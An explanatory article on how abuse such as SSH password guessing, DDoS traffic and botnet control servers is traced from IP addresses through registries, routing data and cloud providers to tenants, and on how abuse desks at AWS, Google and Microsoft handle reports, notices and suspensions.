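# Tracing Abuse Reports from IP Addresses and Network Traffic to Cloud Tenants

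## What an IP address identifies in a cloud

A public cloud is a set of data centres whose owner rents out computers to anyone with an account and a means of payment. A customer can start a machine in minutes, use it for an hour and delete it. When an attack comes from such a machine, the victim's records often hold little more than an IP address, the number that routers use to deliver data across the internet. Tracing cloud abuse means identifying the customer and the machine behind that address so that somebody can stop the attack.

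Server operators often find password guesses from addresses at large clouds in their login records. Uphill Security's *Harvesting SSH Credentials* (2026) reports 1,531,053 attempts in July 2026 to log in to 15 decoy servers around the world over SSH, the standard protocol for controlling a server remotely. The attempts came from 6,790 addresses. The big clouds stood out much more for the number of their addresses than for the number of attempts. Microsoft's network had 303 of the addresses, more than any other network, and the American cloud company DigitalOcean came third with 259. A DigitalOcean address made about 112 attempts on average over the month, while just 110 addresses at a company called TechTies made 29% of all attempts.

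The pattern is old. *Measuring and Clustering Network Attackers using Medium-Interaction Honeypots* (2022) found that its attackers' addresses belonged mostly to large clouds, along with Chinese networks, and suggested that malicious scanners rent their addresses. PC Gamer reported that Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attack, also ranked clouds as the top sources of distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks in late 2025. These attacks flood a target with traffic from many machines at once, and Cloudflare similarly pointed to how easy virtual machines are to rent.

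Blocking the address protects one server. To stop the machine, somebody has to identify the company that controls the address, the customer who was using it at the time, and which of that customer's machines sent the traffic. Stopping whoever is responsible also requires finding the program that did the guessing and the person or system that directed it. The server operator can normally identify only the company, because of how addresses work.

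### Addresses, ports and connections

An IPv4 address, still the usual kind, is four numbers between 0 and 255, such as 203.0.113.25. A public address works across the whole internet, while a private one works only inside its own network. *Address Allocation for Private Internets* (Rekhter, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) lists three blocks of addresses that any organisation may use internally without asking permission: those beginning with 10, with 172.16 through 172.31, and with 192.168. Many networks therefore have a machine at 10.0.0.5, and an outsider who receives a complaint about that address can't tell from it which machine is meant.

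A rented cloud machine often has both a private and a public address. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives each machine a private address from the customer's own range and, if the customer wants one, a public address from a pool that Amazon owns, according to its *Amazon EC2 instance IP addressing*. Several machines can also share one public address for outgoing traffic through network address translation (NAT), so a public address may not identify a single machine.

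An IP address gets data to a machine, and a port number determines which program receives it. SSH servers conventionally listen on port 22 and encrypted websites on port 443. The machine that opens a connection also uses a port, usually a temporary one that its operating system picks. For example, a password-guessing connection might run from 203.0.113.25, port 51514, to 198.51.100.7, port 22, over TCP, the protocol that carries SSH. The source address, source port, destination address, destination port and protocol are together called the five-tuple, which identifies one connection among all those open at a given moment. Ports are reused, so identifying a connection later also requires the time. AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs* ask people who report an intrusion attempt for all five items plus the date, time and time zone.

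The source address of SSH traffic is generally genuine, because TCP requires the two sides to exchange packets before any login can begin, and a sender who forged the address would not ordinarily receive the replies. UDP has no such exchange. Cloudflare (2026) describes attackers who send small UDP queries under the victim's address, so that the servers they query flood the victim with answers. Even on port 22, the usual port for SSH, an opening packet can carry a forged address. GreyNoise's *SSHole (CVE-2026-123158) Activity 2026* (2026) counted traffic to the company's sensors in early November 2026, after the disclosure of a flaw in the SSH software OpenSSH. Of 8.46 million opening packets, 5.74 million led to a full connection. The rest were not necessarily forged, since many scanners don't complete the connection, but only a full connection is good evidence that something at the source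 address received the replies. It may still be a relay, which passes on traffic from elsewhere.

### Domains, networks and registries

Some traces start from a domain, such as example.com, which the domain name system (DNS) translates into an IP address. Whoever controls the domain can point it at a different machine, and AWS warns that such a change may take up to 24 hours to spread. Most domains also share an address with others. Habib, Durumeric and colleagues, whose measurements PPC Land (2026) reported, found that only 0.2% of .com, .net and .org domains had their own address in February 2025, and that 50 addresses served 55% of them. Many of those domains were parked, meaning that nobody was using them, but the top 50 addresses still served 48% of the total after the researchers excluded addresses that hosted only parked domains. A complaint about one website therefore needs the exact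 web address of the page as well as the IP address.

The internet is a collection of separately run networks. An autonomous system is a network, or a group of networks, that presents a single routing policy to the others. Each has a number. In the Uphill Security data, Microsoft's is AS8075 and DigitalOcean's is AS14061. *The Internet Numbers Registry System* (Housley, Curran and colleagues, 2013) describes the hierarchy that distributes IP addresses and these numbers. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority supplies five regional registries, which roughly cover Africa, the Asia-Pacific region, North America, Latin America, and Europe with the Middle East. The regional registries supply internet and cloud providers, which supply their customers. A registry has to keep accurate entries so that no two parties hold the same address, and anyone can look those entries up.

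Looking up a cloud IP address identifies the cloud provider but not the customer using the address. For example, ARIN, the North American registry, publishes a contact entry for abuse from Amazon's rented machines. It contains a Seattle street address, an email address for complaints, a list of the details to send, and a notice that the activity "originates from a dynamic hosting environment". Commercial monitoring adds little about the customer. For each suspicious address, GreyNoise lists the organisation that runs the network, its autonomous system number, a country, and whether the network is a hosting company or an ordinary internet provider. Its November list includes an address belonging to Zillion Network Inc., AS54801, with Taiwan as the country and hosting as the network type. It does not name the customer renting the address, which is information Zillion would hold.

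### From the provider to the person

A cloud provider's customer is called a tenant and is represented by an account, which some clouds call a project or subscription. The tenant rents instances, each a running virtual machine or container. According to AWS's *Networking in Amazon EC2*, an account has its own virtual network, which an instance joins through a virtual network card that holds its private address. The instance keeps a public address from Amazon's pool only until it stops, and AWS states that such an address is "not associated with your AWS account". To trace the address to an account later, the provider therefore needs an assignment record showing which instance held it and when.

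The whole chain of identifications looks like this.

| Step | Record needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Address to provider | Registry entries and routing data | Anyone can look them up |
| Provider to account | Assignment record: which account and resource held the address, from when until when | The provider |
| Account to instance | The same record or, where instances share an address, logs of individual connections | The provider, the tenant or both |
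| Instance to program | Lists of running programs, system logs, the contents of disk and memory | Mainly the tenant |
| Program to the person or system directing it | Login histories, payment details, instructions the program received | The tenant, the provider, other companies, sometimes nobody |

In the simplest case, the provider can identify both the account and the instance from one assignment record. When a tenant runs many machines behind one address, the provider can identify the account immediately but may not know which machine to stop.

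Outsiders can trace an IP address to a cloud provider but not to a customer account, because providers keep that information private. AWS does not disclose customer information to people who report abuse. It will mediate between the reporter and the customer, but it shares information only with permission from whoever controls the resource, and it handles government requests for customer information through a separate law-enforcement process. Google tells reporters that it may forward parts of a complaint to the customer, if it can identify one. Some outsiders therefore send what they know to the providers. Cloudflare gives network operators a free feed of the addresses that take part in DDoS attacks so that they can find the accounts responsible, and more than 800 networks have signed up.

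Sometimes you can infer who runs a machine from a company website it hosts, or from reverse DNS, which translates an address back into a name. But the provider's customer may be somebody else, such as a reseller.

The tenant usually has to find the program. According to AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*, the company passes the complaint to the customer, who has to identify the activity and confirm that it has stopped. The tenant may then have to work out which of its own users is responsible, because a tenant can run a service with thousands of users, and AWS holds the tenant responsible for what they do.

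If a customer will not or cannot act to stop an attack, AWS can suspend the account's access to the specific resource involved. To do this, AWS needs to know which instance was involved, but not what was running there or on whose orders. Tracing an attack only as far as the instance can therefore be enough to stop it from that machine, but whoever was behind it can still rent another.

### Whom a trace can reach

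The tenant that the provider finds may be a willing abuser, a victim whose machine someone else has taken over, or a bystander who now holds an address that an attacker used earlier. The target of the attack cannot tell which from the address.

Willing abusers rent machines to misuse them, often giving false details. A common purpose is to run a botnet, a group of compromised devices under one operator's control. The operator sends them orders and collects stolen data through a command-and-control (C2) server. Spamhaus (2026), which tracks the addresses and domains of such servers, found 14,952 of them between January and June 2026, 30% fewer than in the previous six months. DigitalOcean hosted 1,017 of the newly observed ones, Amazon 335 and Microsoft 172. Spamhaus blames high counts on providers, or their resellers, that vet new customers poorly. If so, tracing a server to an account may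 yield a made-up name, but the provider can still switch the server off.

A botnet case can involve both cloud tenants and victims whose devices were hijacked. In March 2026 American authorities acted against four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which had hijacked more than three million devices, mostly things like web cameras, video recorders and home routers. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports that investigators seized domains and virtual servers, and it acknowledges help from Amazon, DigitalOcean, Google, Oracle and others. A target of these botnets would have seen the addresses of the cameras and routers, whose owners had no part in the attack. The operators also sold access to other criminals, so even the person who ran the C2 server may not have chosen the target.

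Servers fall victim in the same way. HoneyLabs' *583 servers scanned SSH for 28 hours* describes a sweep on 3 and 4 September 2026 in which 583 machines on 391 networks connected to the company's sensors, read the version of the SSH software and disconnected without trying a password. Most connected only once, too seldom to trigger any alarm that counts connections per address. All used the same custom-built program, which HoneyLabs had never seen before. About nine in ten of the machines HoneyLabs could look up were running mail services, and of those whose operating system it could date, two thirds no longer received security updates. HoneyLabs concludes that someone was using small organisations' neglected mail servers. The evidence is circumstantial, but hundreds of unrelated mail administrators are unlikely to have installed the same scanner in the same 28 hours. Reverse DNS gave 242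 of the addresses a name like "mail" or "smtp", so an outsider could also make a fair guess at the owners. Suspending such a machine stops both the scan and the organisation's email, and wiping it may destroy the only local trace of who put the program there.

When an attacker stops an instance, its public address can return to the provider's pool and be assigned to another customer's new instance. If an abuse complaint lacks an accurate time, the provider may match it to that second customer, who may then search an uncompromised machine for an intruder. Google calls the timestamp and time zone critical because its customers launch machines on demand. AWS takes into account which address was active when the reported activity took place, and it invites customers who believe it has the wrong party to reply in the case's email thread.

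## Finding the provider and writing a usable report

An abuse report goes to the company that runs the network behind the attacking address. Before looking for that company, the reporter should check that the traffic really came from the address.

### Checking the source address

In October 2024, someone began sending packets with the forged source addresses of servers in Tor, a network of volunteer relays that hides its users' locations. The packets looked like port scans, which are attempts to find out what services a machine offers, and many of the recipients' systems automatically sent abuse reports to hosting companies such as OVH and Hetzner. According to *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), a post on the Tor Project's blog, a few relays temporarily went offline although they had scanned nobody. Investigators found the real source and had it shut down on 7 November, but some relay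 operators still had to get their accounts back.

The recipients could have avoided this by checking whether a TCP connection had opened. The server answers the opening packet, called a SYN, with a random number that the client has to send back, increased by one. A forger doesn't receive the answer and so would have to guess the number from about four billion possibilities.

A failed password in an SSH log is therefore strong evidence, while a firewall entry for a blocked packet to port 22 shows only that a SYN arrived. A single UDP packet is equally weak evidence, but a longer UDP exchange can be good evidence if the sender had to repeat a random value that the server had sent.

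A network can prevent forgery by dropping outgoing packets whose source address isn't its own, but nobody knows how many networks do. *State of IP Spoofing* collects results from volunteers who run a test program for CAIDA, an internet measurement group. Of 777 networks they tested over IPv4 without NAT in the way, 202 let out at least some forged packets. *Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found far less filtering in January 2026, when only 11% of 2,648 IPv4 networks consistently blocked forged packets. However, one of its methods can detect networks that fail to filter but not networks that do filter, which makes filtering look rarer than it is. The networks CAIDA's volunteers tested aren't a random sample.

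Filtering also tends to be coarse. A block, or prefix, such as 203.0.113.0/24 contains 256 addresses that share their first 24 bits, and a smaller number after the slash means a larger block. Wang and colleagues measured the precision of some outgoing IPv4 filters, and about two thirds of them worked on blocks between /16 and /24. A machine behind such a filter can still send packets that carry any other source address in its block. A reporter who relies on a SYN alone may therefore accuse the wrong customer, even after finding the right company.

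### Looking up the network

The registries' public entries are the usual place to start. The older lookup protocol, WHOIS, returns loosely formatted text, while its successor, RDAP, returns similar information in a form that software can read reliably. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that RDAP's coverage lagged behind WHOIS's, so if one gives no contact, it's worth trying the other.

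A lookup can return several entries for the same address, because companies divide their blocks and pass parts on to customers. ARIN requires a company that reassigns a block of eight or more IPv4 addresses to register the change within seven days. *WHEREIS* (Beverly, Phokeer and Gasser, 2026) counted 8.2 million IPv4 entries at the five registries as of October 2024. About 95% of them covered only part of a larger block that a network announced as a whole. For example, ARIN lists 104.148.63.0/24 under a Brazilian company, Web Omega do Brasil, within a larger block that has its own entry. The smaller entry normally gets you closer to the user of the address, but a tenant who rents one cloud machine with one address gets no entry.

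The entries can also mislead. An employee of one registry told Beverly and colleagues that it checks whether applicants comply with its policies before it assigns addresses, but afterwards investigates only when somebody complains. The country in an entry may be where the company has its office, not where its servers are. One block was registered to an organisation in Burkina Faso, but a server using one of its addresses was in Ashburn, Virginia.

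Routing data show which network is carrying the traffic. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which address blocks they can deliver to, and public projects such as Route Views record these announcements. Routers follow the most specific announcement that covers an address, so the reporter should find the smallest announced block that contains the address and note which autonomous system announced it. The reporter needs announcements from the time of the attack, since routes can change.

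AWS, Google and Microsoft also each publish a machine-readable file of their cloud address ranges. Most entries give a service and a region, meaning a group of data centres. In Amazon's file, for example, a block might be listed under us-east-1, the region in northern Virginia, and EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. If the service is CloudFront instead, the address belongs to servers that deliver many customers' websites, so it would be a mistake to search for one rented machine. None of the files names a tenant. They change often, so it makes sense to save the version that was current when the attack happened.

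### Leased and customer-owned addresses

Sometimes the registry and the routing data lead to different companies. IPv4 addresses are scarce, so some companies rent out blocks they hold without supplying the internet connection. Some cloud providers indirectly encourage this by charging extra for the IPv4 addresses they supply but not for those customers bring themselves. A tenant can avoid the charge by renting a block from a broker and having the cloud provider announce it.

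*Sublet Your Subnet* (Du, Fontugne and colleagues, 2024) gives an example involving three companies. GCI Network held the block 213.210.0.0/18 and announced it from its own network. The broker IPXO maintained the registry entry for one piece, 213.210.33.0/24, which Google's network announced. A complaint to the registry contact could have gone to the broker or the holder, neither of which provided the connection.

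To find such cases, Du and colleagues looked for blocks that a holder had passed on to somebody else and that a network with no known link to the holder was announcing. They counted 47,318 in April 2024, or 4.1% of all announced IPv4 blocks. In a test on blocks whose status they knew, 98% of those the method classed as leased were leased, but it missed 18% of the leases, mostly because nobody was announcing those blocks yet. Leased blocks were about five times as likely as others to be announced by a network on a Spamhaus blocklist, although only 1.1% of leased blocks were. This compares the announcing networks and doesn't measure how many attacks came from leased addresses.

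A cloud's published list can also omit addresses that customers bring. AWS's list does, so an address missing from it may still belong to a machine in an Amazon data centre. Routing data will usually show this, because Amazon's network announces the block.

When the records disagree, the reporter should write to the network that announces the address, since that network can cut the machine off, and copy the holder or broker, who can end the lease. Writing only to the contact for the smallest block is risky because whoever rented the block may have supplied that contact, which would send the complaint to the attacker.

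### Websites behind a content delivery network

A report about a malicious website can also reach the wrong company if the site uses a content delivery network (CDN), as many do. A CDN is a set of servers around the world that receive visitors' requests on a site's behalf. The domain resolves to one of the CDN's addresses, and the CDN fetches pages as needed from the origin, the machine where the site is stored. DNS and registry lookups therefore identify the CDN rather than the hosting provider.

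A CDN hides the origin server's address only for traffic that comes in through the CDN. If the origin server tries to guess passwords on other machines, the victims normally see its own address or that of its network's NAT. A CDN is therefore a bigger obstacle to reporting a phishing page than to reporting an SSH attack.

Cloudflare runs one of the largest CDNs. Its *Our approach to abuse* explains that it cannot take down a site it doesn't host, so it forwards the complaint to both the site's operator and the hosting provider. It tells the hosting provider the origin's IP address, which the reporter could not see. Depending on the complaint, it may also send the reporter details for following up. According to *Customer abuse report obligations*, if a customer doesn't supply and monitor an abuse contact, reports go to the hosting provider.

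The operator of a phishing site is probably the criminal, so forwarding them a complaint warns them to move the site. For some categories of abuse, Cloudflare lets the reporter ask it not to tell the operator. Cloudflare also hosts content itself through services such as Pages and Workers. If somebody stores malware or part of a C2 system there, Cloudflare can disable it directly, and the reporter doesn't need to find another company.

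### Mailboxes, forms and formats

Once you know the company, you should be able to send your report to the mailbox "abuse" on its domain, such as abuse@example.com. Under RFC 2142, an internet standard from 1997, organisations should accept complaints there. Registry entries often list an abuse address too.

Many of these mailboxes don't work. In 2018 the malware-tracking project abuse.ch began sending automatic complaints to hosting companies. Its *Measuring Reaction Time of Abuse Desks* (2018) reports that some addresses did not exist, some mailboxes were full, and one company accepted email only from its own customers. Spam filters also rejected complaints because they contained the malicious web address being reported. *WHOIS Right?* (2024) cites earlier campaigns to notify the owners of vulnerable systems in which more than half of the emails to addresses from WHOIS bounced. *Vulnerability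 Disclosure or Notification?* notes that contacts looked up by hand can also be wrong.

An abuse desk can receive hundreds of reports a day, all laid out differently, and standard formats are meant to solve this. The Abuse Reporting Format (ARF) is for complaints about email. An ARF report has a readable explanation, a set of labelled fields for software, and a copy of the offending message or its headers. X-ARF extends the idea to other kinds of abuse, so the evidence can be a log of login attempts. A desk that supports X-ARF can extract the address and time without a person reading the email. But abuse.ch had seen very few hosting companies adopt X-ARF by 2018, and the big clouds have built their own forms.

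Forms can prompt reporters for missing details before they submit a report, but abuse.ch disliked them because they made automatic reporting impossible. Microsoft largely answers this objection by offering a programming interface (API) for reports as well as a form. AWS has no such API. It accepts reports by email but handles those sent through its form faster.

### The details a provider needs

AWS publishes differing lists of what to include in an abuse report. In its ARIN entry, AWS asks for both IP addresses and the destination port, but not the source port. In a shorter set of instructions, it asks only for the target's address, a time with its time zone, and log samples. The longest list, in AWS's FAQs, is the safest to follow when reporting to any provider.

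| | AWS | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses and ports | Source and target addresses, both ports, protocols | Source address; the rest can go in the logs | Malicious address or URL; the rest can go in free text or an attachment |
| Time | Date, time and time zone | Timestamp and time zone | Date and time |
| Evidence | Log extracts that show intensity and duration | Log file; full headers of web requests if available | Free text and an attached file |
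| Several addresses | One email with a table of addresses, times and log lines | Preferably a separate report for each | Up to 10 per report on the website, more through the API |

Google's form for rented machines accepts the time only in hours and minutes, so the seconds have to go in the log extract. Google also tells reporters to remove sensitive information from their logs. An SSH log can contain passwords, because people sometimes type them where the username should go. If Google forwards the complaint to the customer, it leaves out the reporter's name and email address.

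Microsoft sorts reports by type. For IP addresses, its *Abuse Report* lists brute force (guessing passwords), denial of service, malware, spam and other illegal activity. *What's New in the MSRC Report Abuse Portal and API* (2024) warns that a report that mixes types may be impossible to act on. The API also checks the details of each report as it arrives. In an example from *New and Improved Report Abuse Portal and API!* (2021), it rejects a report with a wrongly formatted date, so the sender learns of the error immediately.

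The provider can use the source address and time to find who held the address at that moment. If it keeps flow records, it can use the target's address and port to look for the same connection there. If it finds none, it has reason to suspect a forged source address or a mistake in the report. The protocol helps it judge whether the address was forged, since source addresses are easier to forge over UDP than over TCP. The source port can distinguish machines that share an address. The log extract helps the abuse desk tell an attack from a user who mistyped a password twice.

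A reporter can't supply a source port that the server never recorded. In *Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers* (RFC 6302), Durand, Gashinsky and colleagues (2011) advised server operators to record the port along with the time to the second. The global pool of unassigned IPv4 addresses had just run out, and they expected internet providers to put more and more customers behind each address. Some NAT systems reuse a port almost as soon as a connection closes, so a time recorded only to the nearest minute may match several customers. Durand and colleagues also recommended setting the clock from a reliable source and writing times in UTC, the global reference time, because a time zone can get lost as a report passes between organisations.

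Many operators have not followed this advice. *Approaches to Address the Availability of Information in Criminal Investigations*, a later draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes internet standards, noted that servers did not routinely log source ports. The Apache web server's standard log formats still omit the port, while OpenSSH records it with each failed password. Web server operators have to change the log format before an attack, because the port cannot be recovered afterwards.

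### One attack, two reports

Suppose that a company in Paris finds password guesses in the log of its SSH server. The example below is invented and uses addresses that the standards reserve for documentation. An annoyed administrator might send this to the cloud provider:

> Your IP 203.0.113.25 hacked our server last Tuesday around 3. Please deal with it.

The same administrator could have sent this:

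```
Type:      SSH password guessing (brute force)
Source:    203.0.113.25
Target:    198.51.100.7, TCP port 22
First:     2026-11-03 14:07:31 UTC
Last:      2026-11-03 14:19:02 UTC
Volume:    412 failed logins, none successful
Clock:     synchronised with a public time server
Contact:   security@example.net

Log extract (all times UTC):
14:07:31 Failed password for root from 203.0.113.25 port 51514 ssh2
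14:07:33 Failed password for root from 203.0.113.25 port 51520 ssh2
14:19:02 Failed password for root from 203.0.113.25 port 58806 ssh2
```

The provider can't work out from the first message when to look. "Last Tuesday" depends on when the administrator wrote it, and "3" could mean morning or afternoon. Three in the afternoon is 14:00 UTC in Paris but 20:00 UTC in New York, and the provider doesn't know where the server is. If two tenants held the address that day, the provider can't reliably choose between them. The second report gives a window of under twelve minutes.

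The word "hacked" doesn't help much either. It might refer to a stolen database or to a single blocked packet whose source address somebody could have forged. The second report rules out ordinary forgery because it records password attempts. It also shows that none of the guesses worked, so the provider is dealing with an attempt, not a known break-in.

Suppose the provider finds the right tenant, and the tenant has 200 machines behind 203.0.113.25. The first message wouldn't help to choose among them, because the administrator gave neither a target nor a port to search for, and a busy service may open thousands of connections a minute. With the second report, the provider or tenant can search for TCP traffic to port 22 on 198.51.100.7. If the NAT records are detailed enough, they can use source port 51514 and the time 14:07:31 to identify a single connection.

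The second report could still be fake. Anyone can type three convincing log lines, and a competitor or an angry former customer may have a motive to do so. The provider can check the lines against its own traffic records, but only because the report includes enough detail.

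## How an abuse desk handles a report

An abuse desk checks a report, decides how urgent it is, finds the customer concerned, and then either writes to that customer or cuts off the machine. AWS, Google and Microsoft each publish parts of this procedure, mostly as advice to customers who have received a complaint. The best public guide to the stages they leave out is a set of best practices for hosting and cloud companies from an industry body, the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG, 2015). It recommends what to do at each stage, but companies don't have to follow it.

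### Intake and priority

The desk turns each report into a ticket with a number and a timestamp. M3AAWG recommends an automatic acknowledgement that includes the ticket number and the original complaint. People who send reports in bulk can use a separate address that doesn't send acknowledgements. For most reports, M3AAWG considers the acknowledgement a sufficient answer.

The desk also has to deal with duplicate reports. A machine that guesses passwords across the internet can set off hundreds of complaints, and some reporters repeat themselves. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) describes an automated system that sent a Dutch hosting company the same complaint about a DDoS attack every 15 seconds. M3AAWG advises desks to keep their tickets searchable so staff can gather all the reports about one problem. Keeping the duplicates after merging them makes sense because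 each separate victim supplies another time and target to check against the provider's records.

Then the desk classifies the report. Microsoft makes reporters choose a category themselves, while a desk that accepts free-form email has to sort the messages. The category largely determines the priority, for which M3AAWG suggests this order:

| Priority | Types of abuse |
|---|---|
| Critical (P0) | Child exploitation, offensive or harmful content, data theft from the company itself |
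| High (P1) | Botnet C2 servers, DDoS attacks, data theft on or from the network |
| Medium (P2) | Malware, phishing pages, password guessing |
| Low (P3) | Spam, websites advertised by spam, remote file injection |
| Very low (P4) | Port scanning, defaced websites, exploitable services, comment spam |
| Varies by country | Copyright and trademark complaints |

The Paris company's report of 412 failed logins would get medium priority. A C2 server ranks higher because switching it off can disrupt a whole botnet. Port scanning ranks near the bottom because a scan does little damage by itself, so a desk may ignore the preparations for an attack. HoneyLabs observed a sweep by 583 neglected mail servers in which no machine tried a password. A desk would probably have given a report of it the lowest priority.

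M3AAWG advises desks to adjust the priority order case by case. A huge spam campaign, for example, may deserve attention before the C2 server of a dormant botnet. AWS, Google and Microsoft don't publish how they rank reports.

### The notice and the deadline

Once the provider has matched the address and time to an account, it usually emails the customer. AWS may include any log extracts that came with the complaint. A customer who doesn't consider the activity abusive can reply and explain why. If AWS gets no reply within 24 hours, it may block the customer's resources or suspend the account. Customers can ask for more time.

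The 24 hours start when AWS sends the notice, and AWS doesn't publish how long it takes to send one after receiving a report. Unless AWS steps in earlier, a machine can keep guessing passwords for a day after AWS identifies the tenant.

Google emails the project's owner. According to Google's *Policy violations FAQ*, the email explains how to fix the problem and gives a limited time to do it, but the FAQ doesn't state how long. Some warnings come from Google's own scans rather than from a complaint. The scans compare a project's behaviour with that of known malicious projects. If Google suspends the project, everything running in it shuts down. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* add that a project still suspended after nine months goes on a list for deletion.

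Microsoft publishes less detail. Its *For Online Services* terms promise "reasonable notice" before most suspensions but don't give a number of hours. In *Azure DDoS*, an April 2022 post on Microsoft's support forum, LilianneChoy-1157 asked for help on behalf of a client who had received such a notice. Microsoft had told the client about a complaint of DDoS traffic from the client's addresses and threatened to suspend the client's deployment if the client didn't respond. The client didn't know how to reach the team that sent the notice.

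When a tenant buys through a reseller, the provider writes to the reseller, which has to find its own customer, and that customer may be another reseller. Microsoft's *Azure fraud notification* describes alerts that go to resale partners when a customer's subscription shows suspicious activity. Microsoft sends alerts about cryptocurrency mining at most once every 24 hours per subscription, and other security alerts at most once an hour.

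| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of priority | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Customer's deadline | 24 hours, unless the notice sets another | In the email; length not published | Not published |
| Suspension without a prior warning | For a security risk, among other reasons | For an emergency security issue | If Microsoft believes it is required |
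| What a suspension covers | Any part of the service | Usually the whole project | As much as "reasonably necessary" |
| Time to decide a dispute | Not published | Two business days, but sometimes up to three weeks | Not published |

### Warning the customer or suspending at once

Under M3AAWG's usual procedure, the provider confirms that the complaint is valid, notifies the customer, allows time for a fix, checks that it worked, and closes the case. The provider suspends some or all of the service if the customer doesn't respond, and ends the contract if the abuse continues.

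This works well when somebody has broken into a customer's machine. The customer may not know about the intruder until the notice arrives, and can then remove the intruder and save its logs while its website stays up. Immediate suspension would punish the customer for being a victim and cut off its users.

If the customer is the attacker, the same notice, with 24 hours to reply, gives them time to copy the stolen data, wipe the machine and open another account under a new name. M3AAWG therefore treats fraudulent accounts as an exception and says the provider shouldn't tell their owners what it is doing or let them retrieve their data.

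Telling a malicious customer from a hacked one is difficult, though the provider has more information than the target does. An account opened yesterday that has done nothing except guess passwords is more suspicious than a five-year-old shop whose server started guessing them last night. But criminals also take over old accounts, so a long history doesn't clear whoever is using the account now.

AWS, Google and Microsoft all reserve the right to suspend a customer without advance warning in some cases. AWS can suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to anyone, so the notice and the suspension can come at the same time. Google can suspend without warning in an emergency, and Microsoft can do so if it believes an immediate suspension is required.

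In May 2025 Microsoft's automated monitoring detected password guessing from a student's virtual machine, and Microsoft immediately suspended the subscription. In *Account Deactivated Without Clear Reason*, Tilada (2025) complained of getting no warning and no answer to a support ticket for over a month. Someone replied on the forum that attackers often exploit machines with open ports, and that Microsoft typically doesn't restore free student subscriptions after a violation. The student may well have been the victim of such an attack. Microsoft loses little by suspending a free account, so the case doesn't show how it would treat a large business.

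The provider can also restrict only part of the service. M3AAWG gives the example of stopping a repeat spammer from sending email. To stop the attack on the Paris company, the provider could block the machine's outgoing connections to port 22 and leave its website running. This gives a compromised customer time to clean up and stops the attack even if the customer is the attacker, but it still reveals that the provider has noticed.

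A full suspension can hinder the clean-up. *Project Suspended for “Hijacked Resources”*, a post on a Google forum, came from a customer who was ready to replace stolen credentials and delete the intruder's machines but couldn't do either while locked out. AWS tells customers in this position to promise to fix the problem as soon as they regain access. Shutting a machine down also erases its memory, which may hold the best evidence of which program was running.

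### Disputes and false reports

A customer who disputes a suspension on Google Cloud has to file an appeal. Google asks what caused the problem, what the customer has done about it, whether the behaviour was intentional and whether someone had compromised the project. Google promises in its FAQ to answer within two business days. But in *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process*, ErikaB (2026), a community manager on Google's forum, acknowledged waits of up to three weeks and warned that sending a second appeal can put the customer back in the queue.

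Public attention can speed up a provider's response. Trotter reports in *Google intrusion detection problems* that a suspended account was restored less than four hours after he tweeted a blog post about it. In 2018, another customer's public complaint led Google to change its rules. 9to5Google reported that Google stopped automatically suspending established customers for suspected fraud if they paid by invoice or other offline means, and that other customers would get a second human review before being suspended. These were payment-fraud cases, so the change doesn't necessarily apply to reports of attacks.

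Cloud providers don't always explain a suspension. In *Subscription disabled without explanation*, a company in Northern Ireland describes how Microsoft closed its paid Azure subscription over "suspicious activity" and repeatedly told it that the decision stood. Such accounts come from customers with a grievance, and cloud providers don't publish how many suspensions they reverse. Google calls it "extremely rare" for its software to mistake legitimate activity for abuse, but gives no figure.

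Some disputes are about which customer had the address, because an address can be reassigned around the time of an attack. A customer who suspects this should compare the time in the complaint with the time its machine acquired the address. The provider can check this in its assignment record, so these disputes are easier to settle than those about what a program was doing.

Malicious reports are harder to catch. The faster a desk suspends tenants based on a complaint, the easier it is to get a rival suspended with invented log lines. In the October 2024 attack on Tor, the false accusations came from honest reporters whose systems had received forged packets. A desk that counted those reports as independent confirmation would have become more confident in a false accusation. A match in the provider's own flow records is much better evidence, because an outsider can't create one by writing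 an email or forging packets from another network.

In M3AAWG's process, the abuse desk starts by checking the complaint, before it contacts the customer. AWS, Google and Microsoft don't publish how often they receive false reports or how they detect them.

Honest reporters also take a risk. Even if a provider removes their names before forwarding their logs, the logs normally contain the address of the attacked machine. A deliberate abuser can use that address to work out who complained, or avoid it in future.

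### One hosting company's records

The large clouds also don't publish what share of reports leads to action. Bijmans and colleagues could measure this at the Dutch hosting company because FIOD, the Dutch fiscal investigation service, had raided it on 22 September 2020 and copied its records. The company, which the researchers don't name, rented out servers in its own data centre. Police and the press had called it "bulletproof", a term for hosting companies that deliberately ignore abuse reports.

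The researchers searched the company's ticket database and two abuse mailboxes at law-enforcement premises. They found 1,309,540 reports from August 2011 onwards and sorted them into categories using keywords such as "phish" and "ddos". When they checked 100 reports by hand, 95 were in the right category. They then looked for messages from the company telling a client about abuse. Some of these messages were in the same ticket as the report. For the others, the researchers looked for reports about the same IP address in the two weeks before the message.

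They found 9,227 notices to clients and counted 34,240 reports as having led to one. That was only 2.6% of all reports, or 9.7% excluding copyright complaints, which made up three quarters of the total.

| Type of abuse | M3AAWG priority | Reports | Led to a notice | Median time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse and harmful content | Critical | 9,247 | 45.6% | 0 hours |
| C2 servers and DDoS | High | 9,480 | 11.1% | 27.5 hours |
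| Malware, phishing and password guessing | Medium | 146,572 | 8.6% | 67.7 hours |
| Spam | Low | 40,118 | 19.0% | 34.0 hours |
| Port scanning and comment spam | Very low | 68,546 | 3.9% | 46.6 hours |
| Copyright and trademarks | Varies | 1,000,730 | 0.4% | 123.7 hours |
| Unclassified | None | 48,167 | 7.5% | 44.5 hours |
| All reports | | 1,309,540 | 2.6% | 48.0 hours |

The times cover only reports that led to a notice, and they end when the company wrote to its client, which may have been long before the abuse stopped. They may also be too short, because the researchers couldn't link a separate notice to a report more than two weeks older.

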